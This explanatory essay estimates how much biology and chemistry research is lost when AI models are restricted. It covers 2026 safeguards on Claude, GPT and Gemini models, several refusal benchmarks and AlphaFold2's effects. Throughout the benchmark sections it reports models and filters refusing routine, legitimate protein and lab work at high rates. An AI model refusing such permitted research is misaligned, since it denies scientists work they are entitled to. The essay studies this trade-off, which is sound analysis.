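# How much science is lost when research-capable AI models are restricted? The evidence on AI's contribution to biology, chemistry and materials research

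## What a restriction on an AI model can cost science, and how the cost is defined

In August 2026, a biologist who asked Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 for help designing a molecule got the answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 5. A safety classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and stops those in a risky category) had flagged the question and re-routed it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists virology, toxicology and molecular design among the subjects that still triggered this fallback, and acknowledges that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

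Developers use such blocks because much of biology is dual-use, meaning the same answer can help make a medicine or a weapon. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the toxic components of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A developer that blocks questions about toxins hinders a few poisoners and an unknown amount of similar research. Anyone deciding whether to use the block would want to know how much research it hinders.

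Restrictions come in four main forms. A developer can decline to release a model, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos, which it had said was too risky to make public, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. It can release the model but block certain topics, with either a flat refusal or a fallback like the one above. It can offer verified access, with fewer blocks for vetted researchers; life scientists can apply for this through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. And a developer or a government can suspend a model that people already use. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from supplying its two newest models to foreign nationals, and the company switched both off for everybody but kept its older Opus 4.8 running, Fortune (2026) reported. The department had lifted the order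 by 30 June, according to a company notice quoted by Willison (2026). GPT-5.6, a rival model, was also restricted, and was still under controlled release in early July, according to *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026).

### The cost is a difference, and the total value of AI is the wrong figure

The cost to science of restricting an AI model is the difference between the research scientists do under the restriction and the research they would have done without it, given the same money. The research they would have done is a counterfactual that nobody can observe, so every estimate of the cost depends on an assumption about it.

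Adding up everything AI contributes to science would overstate the loss from taking a model away, because researchers could do some of that work by other means. Historians made a similar mistake about railroads, long taking it as obvious that they drove American growth in the nineteenth century. In 1962 the economist Robert Fogel asked what would have carried the freight instead, and simulated the canals that Americans would have built. Chicago Booth Review's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?* (2013) reports that output per person in 1890 was only a few percent higher than it would have been without the railroad.

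Fogel's measure is called social savings. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, defines it as the extra amount a society would have to pay to produce the same goods and services by the old methods. If a million people each pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, the saving is $2 million, not the $8 million they spent. Leunig contrasts this with growth accounting, which records how much a technology contributed. Growth accounting always gives the larger figure because it implicitly assumes that the people and capital working with the new technology would otherwise have been idle.

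Scientists who lose access to a model can still turn to the fallback model, other companies' models, specialised software and colleagues. *Asking open models about molecular biology*, by Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick (bede.im, 2026), describes a small case. They wanted a report on how saponin, a soap-like substance, breaks open human cells in a patient's sample so that the microbes' DNA is easier to sequence. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist, graded its report at 75 percent. Four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run) also answered, and two of them, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, earned 85 percent at their highest effort setting. The comparison cost $4.59. Quick wrote the only question and graded the answers himself, and nobody knows how good the blocked answer from Opus 5.5 would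 have been. Still, counting a whole AI-written literature review as lost would greatly overstate the harm from the refusal, because the researchers got several from other models.

A sound counterfactual is necessary, but careful studies that share one can still produce estimates about ten times apart, as happened with railroads. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) went back to Fogel's question and found far larger gains. The Becker Friedman Institute summarised its estimate as a loss of 25 percent of GDP in 1890 without the expanded rail network, compared with 3.2 or 2.7 percent in earlier studies. Canals hardly help in the newer model. *Amplified Gains from Transportation* (Hornbeck, 2025) puts the loss at 27 percent without railroads and at 24 percent with a proposed canal network in their place. The old and new estimates differ largely because they count different things.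 Fogel counted cheaper transport. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also counted the gains when cheaper transport let factories that had been running below their efficient size expand and make more goods worth more than they cost to produce. Research probably has similar spillovers, because a finding gets used far from the lab that paid for it.

### Research that is late and research that never happens

Restrictions delay some research and prevent some entirely. When a scientist does the analysis by hand or waits for the restriction to lift, the loss is the benefit of having the result in the meantime. Research is prevented when, for example, a student picks a different thesis topic, or a small company drops a drug candidate and nobody returns to it.

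The US government faced this distinction when it reviewed gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a virus new properties such as easier spread. The consultants it relied on, Casagrande, Meyer and Berger (2015), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, credited the experiments only with what they could deliver "uniquely, more effectively, or more rapidly" than alternative approaches. By the same criteria, a ban would mean that some results never arrive, some arrive late, and some research is done on time but less well. The consultants quantified the risks but left the benefits largely qualitative, describing the barriers to each benefit where their brief had asked for probabilities.

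In the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), Ronald Atlas of the University of Louisville argues that nobody can quantify the benefits of fundamental research to compare them with its risks, because nobody can predict which breakthroughs it will bring. This seems right for a single blocked project. The argument is weaker for an average over a whole field, which counts both the many projects that lead nowhere and the few that bring enormous benefits. But the average is a fair guide only if the blocked projects resemble the rest, and nobody can check that for research that never happens.

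Delay is easier to reason about, though the harm a month's delay does depends on the research. Christophe Fraser, an epidemiologist at the same meeting, pointed out that there are only days to contain an epidemic at its source, and that afterwards the problem doubles in size every week. A month's delay on a question in basic cell biology may do almost no harm. Anthropic describes its own choices in terms of delay too. It says that holding Fable 5 back until its safeguards were better would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

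### The formula

The loss from a restriction can then take the form of a product:

L = V × u × e × g × b × T

L is the value of the research lost. The six factors are easiest to understand through an everyday example, such as a town that closes its main bridge to certain vehicles.

| Symbol | Meaning | The closed bridge |
|---|---|---|
| V | Yearly value of research in the field | What a year of deliveries is worth to the town |
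| u | Share of that work that would use the model if nothing stood in the way | Share of deliveries whose drivers would choose the bridge |
| e | Share of that use which the restriction blocks | Share of those crossings that the guard turns back, including harmless vans |
| g | Productivity lost relative to the best tool still allowed | How much less a driver delivers by the next-best road |
| b | Pass-through: the share of a change in speed at one step that shows up in finished results | How much of the lost time customers notice; none, if the shop opens at nine and the van still arrives at eight |
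| T | Years the restriction lasts | How long the bridge stays closed |

Every factor except V and T is a proportion, so u × e × g × b × T is a length of time. It measures how far the restriction sets the field back, in years of the field's own output, and multiplying by V converts that into money. The formula treats delay and permanent loss alike, because a field that falls a month behind and stays a month behind has lost a month of results. L is too high if scientists later work extra hours and catch up, and too low if a missed finding would have led to a series of others. L covers only the cost of a restriction. The benefit needs a separate estimate, and could be many times L if the restriction prevents an attack.

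V should be the value of research to everyone who eventually uses it. Research budgets are much easier to look up, but they record only what society paid. The railroad dispute shows how much a narrow accounting of benefits can differ from a broad one.

Estimating u is tricky because it describes use in a world without the restriction, while usage records come from the world with it. Constantinides and Quick complain on bede.im that Claude's blocks are erratic. In the same week, Opus refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a textbook term for a short stretch of genetic sequence) but discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. People who meet such blocks a few times stop asking, and their absence from the usage records then looks like a lack of demand.

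The average over all users is nearly useless as a value for e. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reported at launch that safeguards triggered in under 5 percent of sessions, even though the company had blocked almost all biology queries. The average was low because most users are not biologists. The formula should use the figure for the field in question, including false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks).

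The factor most often misread is g. It compares the restricted model with the best permitted substitute, not with a scientist working unaided. If the substitute is just as good, g is zero and so is L, no matter how valuable the field is or how long the restriction lasts. g can be negative if a scientist who loses access to a familiar model switches to a better one, as could have happened with the saponin question, or if the restricted model would have made persuasive mistakes that wasted months of a laboratory's work. When no substitute can do the work, g reaches its maximum and all of the blocked output is lost.

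The term b accounts for bottlenecks. Most research is a chain of steps, and one slow step can limit the whole process and cancel out time saved elsewhere. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes faster early-stage design as one component of speeding up drug development, and says many of the other components have more to do with policy and operations than with scientific capability. A bottleneck that limits the benefit of AI also limits the loss from restricting it. If saving a month of research would not get a drug to patients sooner, losing that saving would not delay the drug.

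Multiplying averages can give the wrong estimate if the blocked work is not typical of the field. Safeguards target the topics where the model is most capable, which may also be where it helps honest researchers most. If so, an average g for "biology" would be too small. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, find that the returns to AI differ by field and by stage of work. Tools that help design things, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, give strong returns, while tools for generating questions have subtler effects. It is therefore safer to calculate L separately for, say, protein design and literature review, and add the results, than to calculate it once for a whole science.

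L can also overstate the loss. It has the same form as a social saving, and Leunig shows that social savings overstate the benefit of an innovation when costs fall a long way, because people use more of something once it becomes cheap. Under one standard assumption about demand (halving the price doubles the quantity bought), the true gain is 95 percent of the calculated saving when the price falls by a tenth, but only 26 percent when it falls tenfold. L should therefore be fairly accurate when the restricted model is slightly better than its substitutes. When the model is vastly better, L will be too large, because it counts some work that scientists would have tried only because the model made it so easy.

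### What kinds of evidence can fill it

Comparing scientists who use AI with scientists who do not is usually a misleading way to measure its effect. Early adopters may have had more money, students or ambition to begin with, and would have published more anyway. This error, which arises when a tool's users already differed from its non-users, is called selection bias. Most research designs are meant to avoid it.

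A randomised trial assigns the tool by lot, so that apart from the tool the groups differ only by chance. Trials tend to be short and small and to set artificial tasks, so a gain on a two-hour exercise may not carry over to a two-year project. Many trials also give one group an AI model and the other group nothing, which measures the value of AI. To estimate g, a trial would need to give one group the restricted model and the other the best model still allowed.

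When access cannot be assigned at random, researchers often use difference-in-differences. If one country loses access to a model and its neighbour keeps it, the analyst subtracts the change in the neighbour's output from the change in the first country's and attributes what remains to the restriction. This removes any fixed difference between the two countries, but the estimate is wrong if their outputs were already diverging for other reasons. It also measures a relative effect, which people easily mistake for a total. In the railroad work, according to a summary on the website of the NBER, a US economic research organisation, counties with a markedly larger improvement in access to markets gained 20.4 percent in relative productivity, but such results cannot by themselves give the national effect. Similarly, if two laboratories are racing for one discovery and the restricted one loses,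 the comparison shows a large loss even though science as a whole gets the discovery at about the same time.

An event study tracks an outcome before and after the date each person or unit is affected, aligning them all on that date. This shows whether the change began before the supposed cause. The typical error arises because people choose when to adopt a tool. If a chemist subscribes to an AI model in the week a large grant arrives, the chemist's output will rise afterwards, possibly because of the grant. An outside shock like the June 2026 suspension avoids that problem but has others. Anthropic switched the models off for all users at once, so there are no unaffected users to compare with, and the interruption lasted under a month, much less time than it takes to write and publish a paper.

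Benchmarks, fixed sets of scored test tasks, are plentiful and quick to run. Anthropic reports scores of 85.1 percent for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6 percent for Opus 5.5 on designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. The gap that ordinary users face may be much wider than the very small g these scores suggest, because Opus was scored without the safeguards that those users have on. Benchmarks also test models only on tasks with checkable answers and leave out the scientist, who might catch the weaker model's errors or fail to use the stronger one well. Nobody has a reliable way to convert benchmark points into research done per year.

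The last kind of evidence is self-report, where people say how much a tool helped them. Users can say fairly reliably whether they use a model and how often it refuses them, so surveys can help estimate u and e. Their estimates of g are unreliable, because they have to guess how long a task would have taken without the tool. Developers also have a commercial interest in reporting large benefits. Anthropic's claim, reported by pharmaphorum, that Fable 5 has a big lead over other platforms in drug discovery and scientific research therefore deserves some skepticism. The company's admission that its safeguards kept Fable 5 from being usable for professional biology is more credible, because it runs against the company's interest.

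## Which research the restrictions of 2026 blocked

Estimating e, the share of a field's AI use that a restriction blocks, requires the number of requests that safeguards stopped and the total number that scientists in the field made or wanted to make. Developers can count stopped requests from their own records, but the figures Anthropic published in 2026 combine all its users. Outsiders can send a model a fixed set of research tasks and count the refusals, as three groups did in 2026.

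The result depends heavily on what is counted. Suppose a safeguard blocks 5 percent of individual requests at random, and a scientist gives a ten-step analysis to an AI agent (a model that works through a long task by itself). If one block ends the analysis, about 40 percent of such analyses will fail. If a blocked step goes to a weaker model instead, the analysis may still finish, with that step done less well. A value of e is therefore of little use unless its unit, field and date are given.

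### The record of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic says it blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons on its earlier models. Fable 5, launched on 9 June 2026, had a much broader block, which sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. In the launch announcement, Anthropic explained that well-resourced groups might want help with very risky research, and that its models had become better at practical science. It had tested Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, on the outer shell of a simple virus that carries gene therapies into cells. Mythos predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell's assembly better than specialised protein models did. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

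Three days after the launch, an export-control order led Anthropic to switch off both models. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* that the company received the order on 12 June, after officials had learned of a way around the safeguards on Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities. The order applied even to Anthropic's non-citizen employees. When the government lifted it at the end of the month, DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic was preparing to restore Fable 5 worldwide.

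For a biologist without special access, very little changed over the summer:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Claude model that usually handled a question about molecular design |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| By 30 June | The government lifts the export controls | Opus 4.8 |
| 7 August | Anthropic narrows the biology classifier | Opus 5 |
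| 27 August | Anthropic offers scientists 10,000 free or discounted seats | An Opus-class model |

The suspension took the model away from everyone for 18 days, but it is nearly worthless as a test of what biology loses when a model is restricted. Anthropic was already sending biologists' questions to Opus 4.8 before the order, and Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout. Few biologists could have lost access to Mythos 5, because at launch Anthropic had promised it to some biomedical researchers only "in the coming weeks". The suspension did interrupt research in other fields, as well as the parts of biologists' work that don't trigger a classifier, such as writing code to tidy a spreadsheet. But people had only had the model for three days, which is hardly long enough to plan a project around it.

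### Two figures about all users

Two Anthropic figures that seem encouraging for biologists could both be true without a single laboratory researcher getting an answer from Fable 5. They are the launch figure of under 5 percent of sessions and the cut of about 85 percent in biology fallbacks after the August update. This table uses invented numbers to show how that could happen.

| Kind of session (invented numbers) | Sessions | Fallbacks at launch | Fallbacks after the August update |
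|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except biology | 960 | 8 | 8 |
| Health and teaching questions | 34 | 34 | 0 |
| Laboratory research in biology | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| All sessions | 1,000 | 48 | 14 |

At launch, safeguards trigger in 4.8 percent of all sessions in the invented table and in every biology session. An overall rate below 5 percent is compatible with blocking every biology session if biology makes up less than 5 percent of all use. If biology were a fifth of all use, an overall rate of 5 percent would mean that at most a quarter of biology sessions were blocked. The launch announcement does not give biology's share, but the company blocked almost all biology queries, so the invented table is probably close to what happened.

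After the update, fallbacks in biology drop 85 percent, from 40 to 6, but the six research sessions still fall back. The real change was probably less clear-cut. Anthropic measured the cut in its own testing and did not break it down by type of user. It expected the improvement to show up in questions about symptoms or medical test results, students' biology questions, and clinicians' requests for help with patients. Laboratory scientists ask textbook questions too, so some of them presumably benefited. But Anthropic also checked that the retrained classifier still generally triggered on dual-use research, where it was trying to keep e unchanged.

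Three weeks later Anthropic offered scientists free or discounted Claude subscriptions, with an initial 10,000 seats. A principal investigator at a university or non-profit institute could sign up and add the whole laboratory. Anthropic said biologists and chemists would still be limited to Opus-class models. It added in the same announcement that its existing grants of free credits had gone largely to people in the biological sciences. The block therefore fell on the scientists who had used those grants most. For professional biology on Fable 5, e was close to 1 from the launch until at least the end of August.

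A count of triggered sessions also doesn't show how much the safeguards disrupted each one. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* mentions users whose harmless requests tripped the safeguards before the update, and some whose sessions stopped mid-task. A researcher whose session stops may lose an afternoon's work, while one who gets a fallback may barely notice.

### Access for vetted scientists

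Anthropic's answer to the complaints is to give verified researchers access. In June it planned to enrol a small number of researchers from life science organisations, in both basic and applied research. By 27 August it was setting up the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants, but it did not say how many. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Mythos 5.1 as available only through such programmes, with safeguards that Anthropic designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Biologists now apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic identifies the users of Mythos 5.2 only as "a set of vetted organizations".

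Without a membership figure, it is hard to say how far the programme lowers e. If verified laboratories did a tenth of a field's AI-assisted work, e would fall from 1 to 0.9. The effect on the value of the blocked research could be larger, because the organisations that pass vetting may well be big and productive, or smaller, if those organisations had good alternatives.

The programme covers Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos, and gives members more permissive biology safeguards. This implies that ordinary users meet biology blocks on Opus too, as Constantinides and Quick did when Opus 5.5 refused their question about saponin. A scientist can therefore lose twice on one request, first when Fable's classifier passes it to Opus and again when Opus refuses it. The loss from being moved to Opus is the difference between two Claude models, while the loss from a refusal by Opus is the difference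 between Claude and whatever else the scientist can find. An estimate should count these cases separately because g is different for each.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, are again one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's scores for them give a rough idea of how narrow the block is outside biology. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks for AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. If Fable failed all of those tasks, they made up about 1 percent of the total. If a model as good as Opus 5.5, which scored 58.7 percent, completed them instead, they made up about 4 percent. Both estimates assume that the blocked tasks were of average difficulty, and the 0.7-point gap could be partly luck. For protein design, Anthropic lists a score for Mythos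 5.2 but none for Fable 5.2.

OpenAI has a similar scheme for select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims. OpenAI reviews each institution's biosafety, security and intended use. Members get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, though not on anything related to weapons. Institutions apply through their account representative, which probably rules out a student or a small laboratory with an ordinary subscription.

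Google tightened its biology safeguards during the summer. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company took precautions even though it had judged Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below its critical threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In tests that spring, none of the model's refusals came from an external filter. By 2 July nearly all of them did, and the model refused 73.5 percent of high-risk and dual-use questions, up from 45.5 percent. It still answered almost every harmless question, so a new filter does not have to block ordinary biology.

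### Why two benchmarks disagree

That result comes from one of two benchmarks whose findings seem to conflict on how much legitimate biology AI models refuse. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that each concealed a hazard. One routine task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as some researchers do when looking for antivenoms. They tested 16 configurations, each a model paired with software that lets it open files and run programs, and ran every task three times. The agents refused between 7 and 74 percent of the routine tasks, depending on the configuration.

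Marshall and colleagues put 542 written questions to 52 models. They thought models should refuse to answer 398 of these for the general public and should answer the other 144, which concern harmless biology. Most models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, at 76.3 percent. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary by SecureBio, the organisation behind the benchmark, gives that figure as 75 percent. SecureBio concluded that most widely available models rarely refuse legitimate science. LatchBio, the company that ran the agent tests, came to nearly the opposite view. In its *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer and co-author of the study, describes his "daily experience" of using the leading models in May 2026 as "one of frustration".

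Part of the gap comes from the choice of models. BioTIER includes many old, small or open-weight models that have few safeguards and answer nearly everything. Wintermute and colleagues tested only recent models from four companies, and half their configurations ran Claude, whose Opus models refused the most. The choice of models cannot explain the whole gap, because GPT-5.5 was in both studies and refused about 2 percent or less of BioTIER's harmless questions but 44 percent of Wintermute and colleagues' routine agent tasks.

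The kind of task seems to matter more. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models in May with requests for help with protein research, such as designing a molecule that sticks to a given target. They wrote the requests in sets of three that differ mainly in the target, and in the benign version it is an ordinary human protein. Like BioTIER, this is a test of single written messages, with no agent and no files. The same models still behaved very differently:

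| Model | Refused harmless biology questions (Marshall and colleagues) | Refused benign protein research requests (Weidener and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.3% | 76.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 2% or less | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 2% or less | 3.8% |

BioTIER's harmless questions are mostly short and conceptual, like those a student might ask, while the protein requests are for professional work. Refusals of the protein requests rose as the work came closer to making something. The four Claude models together refused 10.1 percent of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6 percent of benign requests to design an enzyme. When the target came from a more dangerous but routinely studied organism, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, they refused 93.1 percent of requests. The average for other companies' models was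 16.5 percent. These numbers are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of its earlier block as covering a narrow selection of bioweapons-related queries.

One result in RefusalBench looks wrong. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, refused 91.5 percent of the benign protein requests, but in BioTIER it refused fewer than 30 percent of the questions that models should refuse. A model that answers most hazardous questions is unlikely to refuse so many requests about human proteins. The cause may be the online service the testers used to reach the model, or the scoring. If the scoring is at fault, the figures for other models could also be too high, although GPT-5.5 also refused a lot of legitimate work in the agent tests.

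The two groups also disagree about which refusals count as mistakes. BioTIER has 149 questions about dual-use research, including ordinary laboratory methods for measuring how much of a pathogen is in a sample. Its designers want models to answer these questions for verified researchers and refuse them to everyone else, so a refusal earns a point. Wintermute and colleagues include dual-use work among their routine tasks and count refusing it as refusing legitimate research. They add that the tasks are not "perfectly safe" and that a developer could reasonably decline some of them. To measure the loss to science, we have to include legitimate dual-use research in e, whether or not blocking it is wise. BioTIER's score on harmless questions therefore understates what a virologist loses. The agent benchmark probably overstates what an average biologist loses, because many of its routine tasks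 contain the alarming words that set off filters.

Most refusals in the agent tests came from such filters, which screen requests and answers separately from the model's own reasoning. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40 percent of routine tasks and the model itself declined another 4 percent. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than tasks with a concealed hazard, and the two refusal rates were strongly correlated across configurations (0.91). Wintermute and colleagues infer that the filters react to words such as "pathogen" much more than to the underlying biology. If so, the vocabulary of research on toxins or infections will trigger far more false positives than that of research on plant growth. Agents probably make this worse, because they produce a lot of text during a task and any of it might set off the filter.

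Whether the filter or the model refused makes little difference to a scientist at the time, but it affects how long the loss lasts, because a developer can relax a filter for a vetted laboratory without retraining the model. RefusalBench suggests that Anthropic's refusals come mostly from a filter. The judges attributed 99.8 percent of them to the same reason, safety policy, which looks more like a filter's standard response than a model's assessment of each case.

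Neither study comes from an entirely disinterested source. Boyle had complained about refusals before the agent benchmark came out, and SecureBio developed BioTIER with some funding from AI firms. The numbers are still usable if one picks the tasks closest to the research in question. For students and teachers, BioTIER's harmless questions are a fair guide, and e is a few percent or less on most models. For a protein-design group that used Opus 4.7 in May 2026, a better starting estimate of e is about three quarters. That group could not assume that another company's model would do the work Opus refused. GPT-5.5 refused 97 percent of RefusalBench's requests to write analysis code, across all three levels of risk, while three of the four Claude models refused just under half of them. None of the three benchmarks covers chemistry, which Anthropic blocked along with biology in June.

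These values also go out of date quickly. Marshall and colleagues repeated their tests on four leading models on 2 July, weeks after first running them. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the high-risk and dual-use questions had fallen by 15 percentage points and Grok 4.20's by 12, although neither model's name had changed.

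## Protein structure prediction: what AlphaFold changed

Science loses something from a blocked request only if the answer would have helped, so an estimate of the loss also depends on what AI adds to research. The best-measured case is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind released it in July 2021, so economists have several years of records to search for its effects.

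A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, typically several hundred, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. This shape, called the protein's structure, determines what the protein does. HIV, for example, relies on an enzyme to replicate. Researchers published the enzyme's structure in 1989, chemists designed molecules to fit into the enzyme and block it, and US regulators approved the first such drug in 1995.

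Reading a protein's chain of amino acids from DNA is cheap, but finding its shape is slow and expensive. In the most common method, X-ray crystallography, researchers purify the protein, grow it into a crystal, fire X-rays at it and reconstruct the shape from how they scatter. According to Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, one structure takes months to years of work and costs $100,000 or more. Many attempts fail. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, report that a large American programme that had streamlined the process got fewer than 3 percent of its chosen proteins to a deposited structure. After five decades, biologists had about 130,000 distinct structures, covering less than 0.1 percent of known proteins.

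AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid chain, which it compares with related chains from many species. Amino acids that tend to change together during evolution are probably close to each other in the folded protein. In a blind test that protein researchers hold every two years, the winners' average score had rarely passed 40 out of 100 up to 2016. AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020, about the level assessors treat as equal to an experiment. In July 2021, DeepMind published the code and some 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost every human protein. A year later, the free database held more than 200 million structures.

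Multiplying those 200 million predictions by $100,000 would value the database at $20 trillion, which is absurd. Even among the roughly half a million proteins that biologists consider most important, only 14 percent were linked to any paper between 2017 and 2024, excluding papers that reported a structure. Nobody was going to pay for experiments on the rest. Leunig describes how social savings calculations overstate benefits when a price collapses, and this is an extreme case.

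Economists like this case because AlphaFold2's effect is easy to isolate. Few people expected the breakthrough, and everyone got the predictions free on the same day, so access didn't depend on having a rich laboratory. AlphaFold2 also does one identifiable task. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, has a nearly complete record of the experimental work that AlphaFold2 might have replaced, because journals require researchers to deposit their structures there.

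### Experimenters carried on

Laboratories deposited experimental protein structures at about the same rate after AlphaFold2's release in July 2021 as before, or perhaps slightly faster, even though they could now download predicted structures instead of running expensive experiments. Hill and Stein counted 61,638 experimental structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024, after removing near-duplicates and Covid-19 proteins. By the end of the period, more than 60 percent of the deposits rested on data collected after the release, so laboratories weren't just finishing old projects. Experimenters as a group also did not move to proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly. The average confidence score of the proteins they worked on fell by one point, on a scale where scores typically vary by ten.

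Structural biologists have good scientific reasons to keep doing experiments. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures in which roughly 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold2 placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold2 also tends to predict a protein's default shape, whereas a drug designer may want to know its shape with a drug attached. But Hill and Stein also raise the possibility that structural biologists may carry on past the point where the results are worth the money, because they have spent their careers learning to do these experiments.

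The predictions did change how the experiments were done. To reconstruct a shape from X-ray data, researchers usually start from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold2, they used this shortcut for just under half of the solved structures that had no detectable similarity to any known structure. That share rose by 21 percentage points afterwards. By the end of the period, when researchers used the shortcut for a protein without a close known relative, they started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

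Many experimenters found AlphaFold2 useful, yet the number of structures barely changed. One possible reason is that AlphaFold2 speeds up the reconstruction at the end, but researchers still have to purify and crystallize the protein. If those steps set the pace, pass-through (b in the formula for the loss) is close to zero for this kind of output. Researchers may also have spent the time they saved on harder proteins, a benefit that a count of structures would miss. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) give some support for this second explanation in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*. They found that structures from papers citing AlphaFold2 came from poorer raw X-ray data than others, but were just as good after adjusting for that difference.

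A flat total also has no comparison group. Without AlphaFold2, deposits might have fallen after 2021, for instance because of the pandemic, or risen faster. The evidence rules out a collapse in experimental work, but not a change of a few percent in either direction.

### Research on proteins whose shape was new

To estimate the wider effect on biology, Hill and Stein used a difference-in-differences design. Their sample is the 546,646 proteins with a prediction in AlphaFold2's database, drawn from SwissProt, a hand-curated list of about 570,000 important proteins. About 8 percent of the sample already had an experimental structure when the predictions came out. A prediction added little for these proteins, so they are the comparison group. The other 92 percent had no structure until the predictions were released, and they are the treated group.

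Hill and Stein counted the papers about each protein, using the links that SwissProt's curators make between papers and proteins as they read the literature. They excluded papers that report a structure, since they wanted to know what other biologists did, and divided the count for each remaining paper equally among its proteins. In one example of such work, researchers studying zebrafish fertilisation knew that a protein on the egg was essential but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold2 gave them the structure of a sperm protein that nobody had connected with reproduction, which led them to a hypothesis that they confirmed by experiment.

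Proteins with a known structure already had far more papers, so Hill and Stein compared percentage changes. They assumed that without AlphaFold2 the number of papers in the two groups would have changed at the same rate, as it had from 2017 to 2020. The table applies their estimated changes to the average number of papers in those years.

| Proteins | Papers a year per 10,000 proteins, 2017–2020 | Papers a year per 10,000 proteins, 2022–2024 | Change |
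|---|---|---|---|
| Already had an experimental structure | 6,250 | about 3,800 | −39% |
| Had no experimental structure | 425 | about 316 | −26% |

If the second group had shrunk as fast as the first, it would have ended up with about 259 papers. It had 316, so the estimated effect is 22 percent more papers. Other ways of counting papers put the effect at 16 to 25 percent on average after the release, and at 35 to 40 percent by 2024.

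Recorded papers fell in both groups, probably because curators take years to process new literature. *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, the NBER's 2026 summary of the study, says that AlphaFold2 "expanded scientific research on previously unstudied proteins". This overstates the evidence, which shows only that proteins without a structure did better than proteins with one. That could happen in two quite different ways.

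Before AlphaFold2, biologists published about 27,000 papers a year on the solved proteins and about 21,000 on the unsolved ones. If AlphaFold2 had no effect on research into solved proteins, a 22 percent rise for the others means nearly 5,000 extra papers a year, or about a tenth more research overall. But if biologists had a fixed amount of time and money and simply moved some of it, papers on solved proteins could have fallen by 9 percent while papers on unsolved ones rose by 11 percent, leaving the total unchanged. The relative rise would be 22 percent in both cases, so the comparison cannot show whether total research grew. Moving attention to neglected proteins could still be worth a lot if the old targets had little left to yield, but the gain is the value of the new projects minus the value of those that scientists dropped. The research lost to a restriction could therefore be worth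 much less than the new projects.

The slow curation could also distort the comparison. Curators skip papers that repeat what they have already recorded. If they are also slower to work through the crowded literature on famous proteins, recent papers on those proteins will be missing more often, and the gap will look like an effect of AlphaFold2. The matching trends before 2021 don't rule this out, because curators have had much longer to process the older papers.

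Citations give limited evidence that AlphaFold2 caused the 35 percent rise. By 2024, papers about unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50 percent more often than papers about solved proteins did, but only about 2 percent of all the papers cited them. Even if all the citing papers existed only because of AlphaFold2, they would explain a rise of just 2 or 3 percent. Most of the effect must come from people who used the predictions without citing them, as Hill and Stein think likely, or from something else.

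Sun and colleagues provide better support. They used software to find gene names in the titles and abstracts of biomedical papers, so they didn't depend on SwissProt's curators. They compared papers likely to use structural information with papers that mention genes but don't use it. By 2025, the share of the first group that dealt with genes lacking an experimental structure was about 5 percentage points higher than the comparison would predict. Two different sources therefore point to the same shift in attention, but because Sun and colleagues measured a share, the increase could again reflect work moving from other genes rather than more research overall.

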